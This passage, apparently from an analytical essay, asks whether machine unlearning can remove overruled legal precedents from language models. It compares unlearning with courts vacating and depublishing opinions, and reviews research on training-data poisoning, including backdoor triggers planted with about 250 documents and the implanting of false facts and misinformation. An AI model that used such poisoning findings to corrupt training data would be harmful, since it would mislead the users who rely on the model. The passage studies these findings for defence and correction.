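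SCRUB did much better on a set of medical scans with only two possible labels, because a model that moves away from the wrong label there moves toward the right one. Some legal questions also have only two answers, such as whether *Jackson* is good law, so a model that unlearns the wrong answer is left with the right one. But a model that stops applying *Jackson* to a police interrogation still has to find the rule that does apply, and unlearning does not provide it.

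Goel and colleagues assumed that the bad items found were a random sample of all the bad items. That would be too optimistic for law, because someone looking for opinions that rest on *Jackson* would first find those that cite it by name and would probably miss those that only restate its rule. The experiments also left out good items that a developer mistakes for bad ones. This mistake would be common with precedents, since most decisions that cite an overruled case don't depend on it.

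### Why repeated errors are hardest to remove

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) found that the result also depends on how much the bad items resemble each other. Random labeling mistakes have nothing in common, so any that remain affect only themselves. A poison pattern is the same in every bad image, so a classifier can relearn it from a few examples and apply it to new images. Retraining with an incomplete list of bad items therefore fails more suddenly when the errors are more regular.

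A retired rule is a highly systematic error because hundreds of opinions may state it in similar words and apply it the same way. A wrong page number in one opinion is closer to a random labeling mistake.

Some evidence points to the same distinction in language models. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When the errors were random, a model with 418 million weights preferred the right answer 87% of the time. When the errors all followed one consistent system, that fell to 49%, about chance. According to the paper, the comparison partly reflects how hard it is to predict which random error will appear. The paper makes no claims about commercial models.

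REM tries to deal with both kinds of error. It adds new neurons to the finished classifier and applies an unlearning method that doesn't need the remaining data. It then trains on the remaining data, directing the effects of any undiscovered bad items into the new neurons, and switches those neurons off. In tests where 10% to 100% of the bad data had been identified, REM was the only method that did well on random, confused and poisoned labels alike. These tests also used image classifiers, and a legal rule may not separate as cleanly from the knowledge around it as a patch in the corner of a picture.

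### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A developer might try to find the undiscovered items by tracing the model's answers back to the training text. The simplest way is to search the training data for the same words. Jha, Allouah and colleagues used this method in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) for songs and books that a rights holder might want a model to stop reproducing.

The words of a famous work appear in unexpected places. Jha and colleagues found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Across the collections they searched, its lyrics appeared on lyrics sites and in a computer program, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Some sources were older than the work they matched, such as text that matched a recent song by The Weeknd because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

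Word matching finds quotations but misses paraphrases, so a 2003 opinion that explained the *Sutton* test in its own words might not match. Word matching also can't show which document caused an answer. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that models can complete a text word for word even when developers have removed exact matches from the training data.

Influence functions address the question of cause. They estimate how a model's loss on an answer *q* would change if one document *z* had been missing from the *n* training documents:

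change in loss(*q*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The two gradients, ∇*L*(*q*) and ∇*L*(*z*), show how changing the model's weights would make the answer or the document more likely. If they point the same way, the document probably supported the answer, and removing it would raise the loss on the answer. *H* measures how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights, so the estimate accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses this kind of estimate to find poisoned training items. But *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so it can only be approximated for a large model. Jha and colleagues consider applying the method to trillions of words an open problem.

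They also measured what happens when a developer uses a keyword search to find the text a model should unlearn. For each of six models, they picked 50 songs and books that the model could partly reproduce and used the search results as the forget set. Unlearning reduced the number of passages the model could reproduce from those works by 21% on average, and from works it was supposed to keep by 23%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 29% of the passages it should have forgotten and 51% of those it should have kept.

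Poor searching caused only some of the collateral damage. When the researchers supplied the exact passages they would later test, unlearning suppressed nearly all of them but still damaged other works, and some models also lost general abilities. In law, the works at risk would be neighboring precedents such as *Edwards v. Arizona*, which uses much of the same language as *Jackson* and is still good law.

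*Confess What You Know* (2026) found that unlearning goes wrong when the forget set omits things the model has learned or includes things it never learned. The paper's method builds the forget set by questioning the model, without using the training data. This could uncover a rule that the model absorbed from paraphrases, but only if someone asks the right questions.

### How little false text is enough

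Developers will always miss some false documents, so it matters how many a model can train on without harm. A study of medical misinformation by Daniel Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, suggests the number can be small. NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with false medical text significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase at 4.8%. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change. A program that compared answers with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though about one in five of its warnings was wrong.

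In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether falsehoods learned in initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They made 0.1% of the initial training data false text, including invented conversations that answered simple comparison questions wrongly. After the later training, a model with 7 billion weights still gave the answer that Texas was smaller than California. The models were consistently biased toward the false answers, with no clear pattern by size. But 0.1% is a lot of text. It would be a billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in a collection of a trillion.

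Later work suggests that the percentage of training data that is poisoned can be misleading. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

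This shows that the effect persists at larger scale for a hidden trigger, but not that 250 documents would implant a false belief. No ordinary document contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean text competes with the poison, whereas a false claim about a well-known precedent has to compete with every document that states the truth. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives rough numbers for false facts, though from further training of a finished model. Qwen3-8B believed 8% of 40 false facts after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500.

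Asking a model about a false fact it was trained on can miss much of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements, such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. A simple program then played a guessing game in which it used a model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, false training raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points because the models' answers also became less consistent.

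Leaving the false statements out of later training didn't help. In one experiment, further training on text that avoided the affected countries raised false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored correct answers to direct questions. But when false statements had fully replaced true ones in the original training, the corrected model picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the original training had included both true and false statements, the corrected model scored 82.7%. Web text usually contains both, so this case is probably more realistic. These corrections were tested on just one small model.

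Tian and Rizoiu ran a second study with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. The Supreme Court similarly dropped the 80% figure from the reoffending claim when it repeated "frightening and high" in *Smith*. A developer who searched a model's answers only for such figures would miss much of the misinformation.

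### Filtering before training

Removing bad documents before training avoids the problems of unlearning, because the model never learns from them. Developers already remove duplicates and use rules to screen out low-quality or toxic text. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such filters would catch false beliefs, which can appear in ordinary, well-written English. They also point out that nobody can check trillions of words by hand. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed that false text can also enter through public discussion pages on legitimate sites, and developed a way to estimate how much of it survives a developer's filtering.

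Retired law would be even harder to filter by quality. A 1995 opinion that applies *Jackson* is carefully written, comes from a court and was correct when the court issued it. A developer could use a citator to exclude flagged cases, but that would also remove their valid parts and leave in unflagged cases that rely on them. And a filter can only act on what people know at the time. A developer who filtered a legal collection perfectly in 2023 would have kept *Chevron* as good law, because the Supreme Court didn't overrule it until 2024.

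### What vacating and depublishing leave behind

Courts can come close to deleting a precedent in two ways. They can vacate a judgment, which usually leaves the opinion in print but without binding force. In California, the state Supreme Court can also depublish an opinion of a lower appeals court by ordering that it not be published. Published opinions of these courts bind the state's trial courts, but lawyers and courts in other cases may not cite or rely on a depublished one.

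Anyone can request depublication in a letter of up to ten pages, within 30 days after the decision becomes final. The Supreme Court can also depublish an opinion without a request. Under its rules, a depublication order does not indicate whether the court thinks the decision was correct. The result of the case stands, and the opinion can still be cited in a few related proceedings, for example to help show that a court has already settled an issue between the same parties.

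The Court of Appeal published *Pateras v. Armenta* in February 2025, and the Supreme Court depublished it in May. The opinion's author, Justice Arthur Gilbert, responded with a column in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that discussed the opinion while warning readers not to cite it. He wanted the Supreme Court to explain its depublications so that judges could learn from their mistakes. Ettinger (2025), in *Court of Appeal justice calls for depublication explanations*, objects that the Court would then be deciding questions of law without hearing arguments on them. The concern is fair, but without reasons nobody can tell which part of an opinion, if any, was the problem.

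Until 2016, a California opinion automatically lost its published status when the state Supreme Court agreed to review the case. Now it stays published during review, and lawyers may cite it for any persuasive value it has. In *It's Time to Replace Summary Depublication by the California Supreme Court*, Kline and Falk welcomed the end of automatic depublication but criticized the Court for keeping the power to depublish selected opinions.

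When the California Supreme Court sends a case back with instructions to vacate a published opinion, the official reports omit the opinion if the bound volume hasn't been printed, according to the Court's *Publication and Citation of Appellate Opinions; Service of Requests for Depublication* (2026). If the volume has been printed, the opinion stays in it, but nobody may cite it, even as persuasive authority. The Court proposed moving this principle from a comment into the rule itself, and in July 2026 it was still considering the change.

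| Act | What happens to the text | What happens to its authority | What tells readers about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacating a judgment | Usually stays in print | No longer binding, sometimes persuasive | A court order, often with reasons |
| Depublication in California | Left out of the official reports | Not citable in other cases | A court order, normally without reasons |
| Vacating in California after the volume is printed | Stays in the volume | Not citable | A court order |
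| Unlearning | The model may no longer be able to reproduce it | The model stops using it, if the method works | Nothing in the model |

Even depublication, the most drastic of the legal acts, leaves an order that a lawyer can find. It removes an opinion's authority without requiring anyone to forget what the opinion said, which is why Gilbert could write about *Pateras* in a newspaper. Unlearning, by contrast, can change a source's authority only by weakening the model's knowledge of it.

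### A model that has forgotten *Jackson*

Suppose a developer wanted to remove *Jackson* from a model completely. The forget set would need to include *Montejo*, since that opinion describes the *Jackson* rule at length before overruling it, and the model could relearn the rule from that description. But the model would then also lose the information that *Jackson* had been overruled.

A lawyer might then give the model a brief that relies on *Jackson* and ask whether the citations are sound. The model would have no more reason to doubt *Jackson* than any other case it didn't recognize. It might approve the citation, or it might report that the case doesn't exist, as with *Cousins*. Either answer would be wrong. A citator could still supply the warning, but only if the system looked the case up. The model also couldn't explain why a trial court in 1995 threw out a confession under *Jackson*.

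Unlearning suits material that nobody needs to recognize, such as a hidden trigger phrase. Even invented cases are a worse fit, because a model that identifies *Cousins* as fake can warn a lawyer who cites it.

A model should stop applying a retired precedent but still know what it held. Jha and colleagues test a similar distinction when they check whether a model that can no longer recite a book still knows facts about it. A legal version would include two questions: whether *Jackson* makes a suspect's waiver invalid today, and what *Jackson* held. A test like TOFU would count a correct answer to the second question as a failure to forget.
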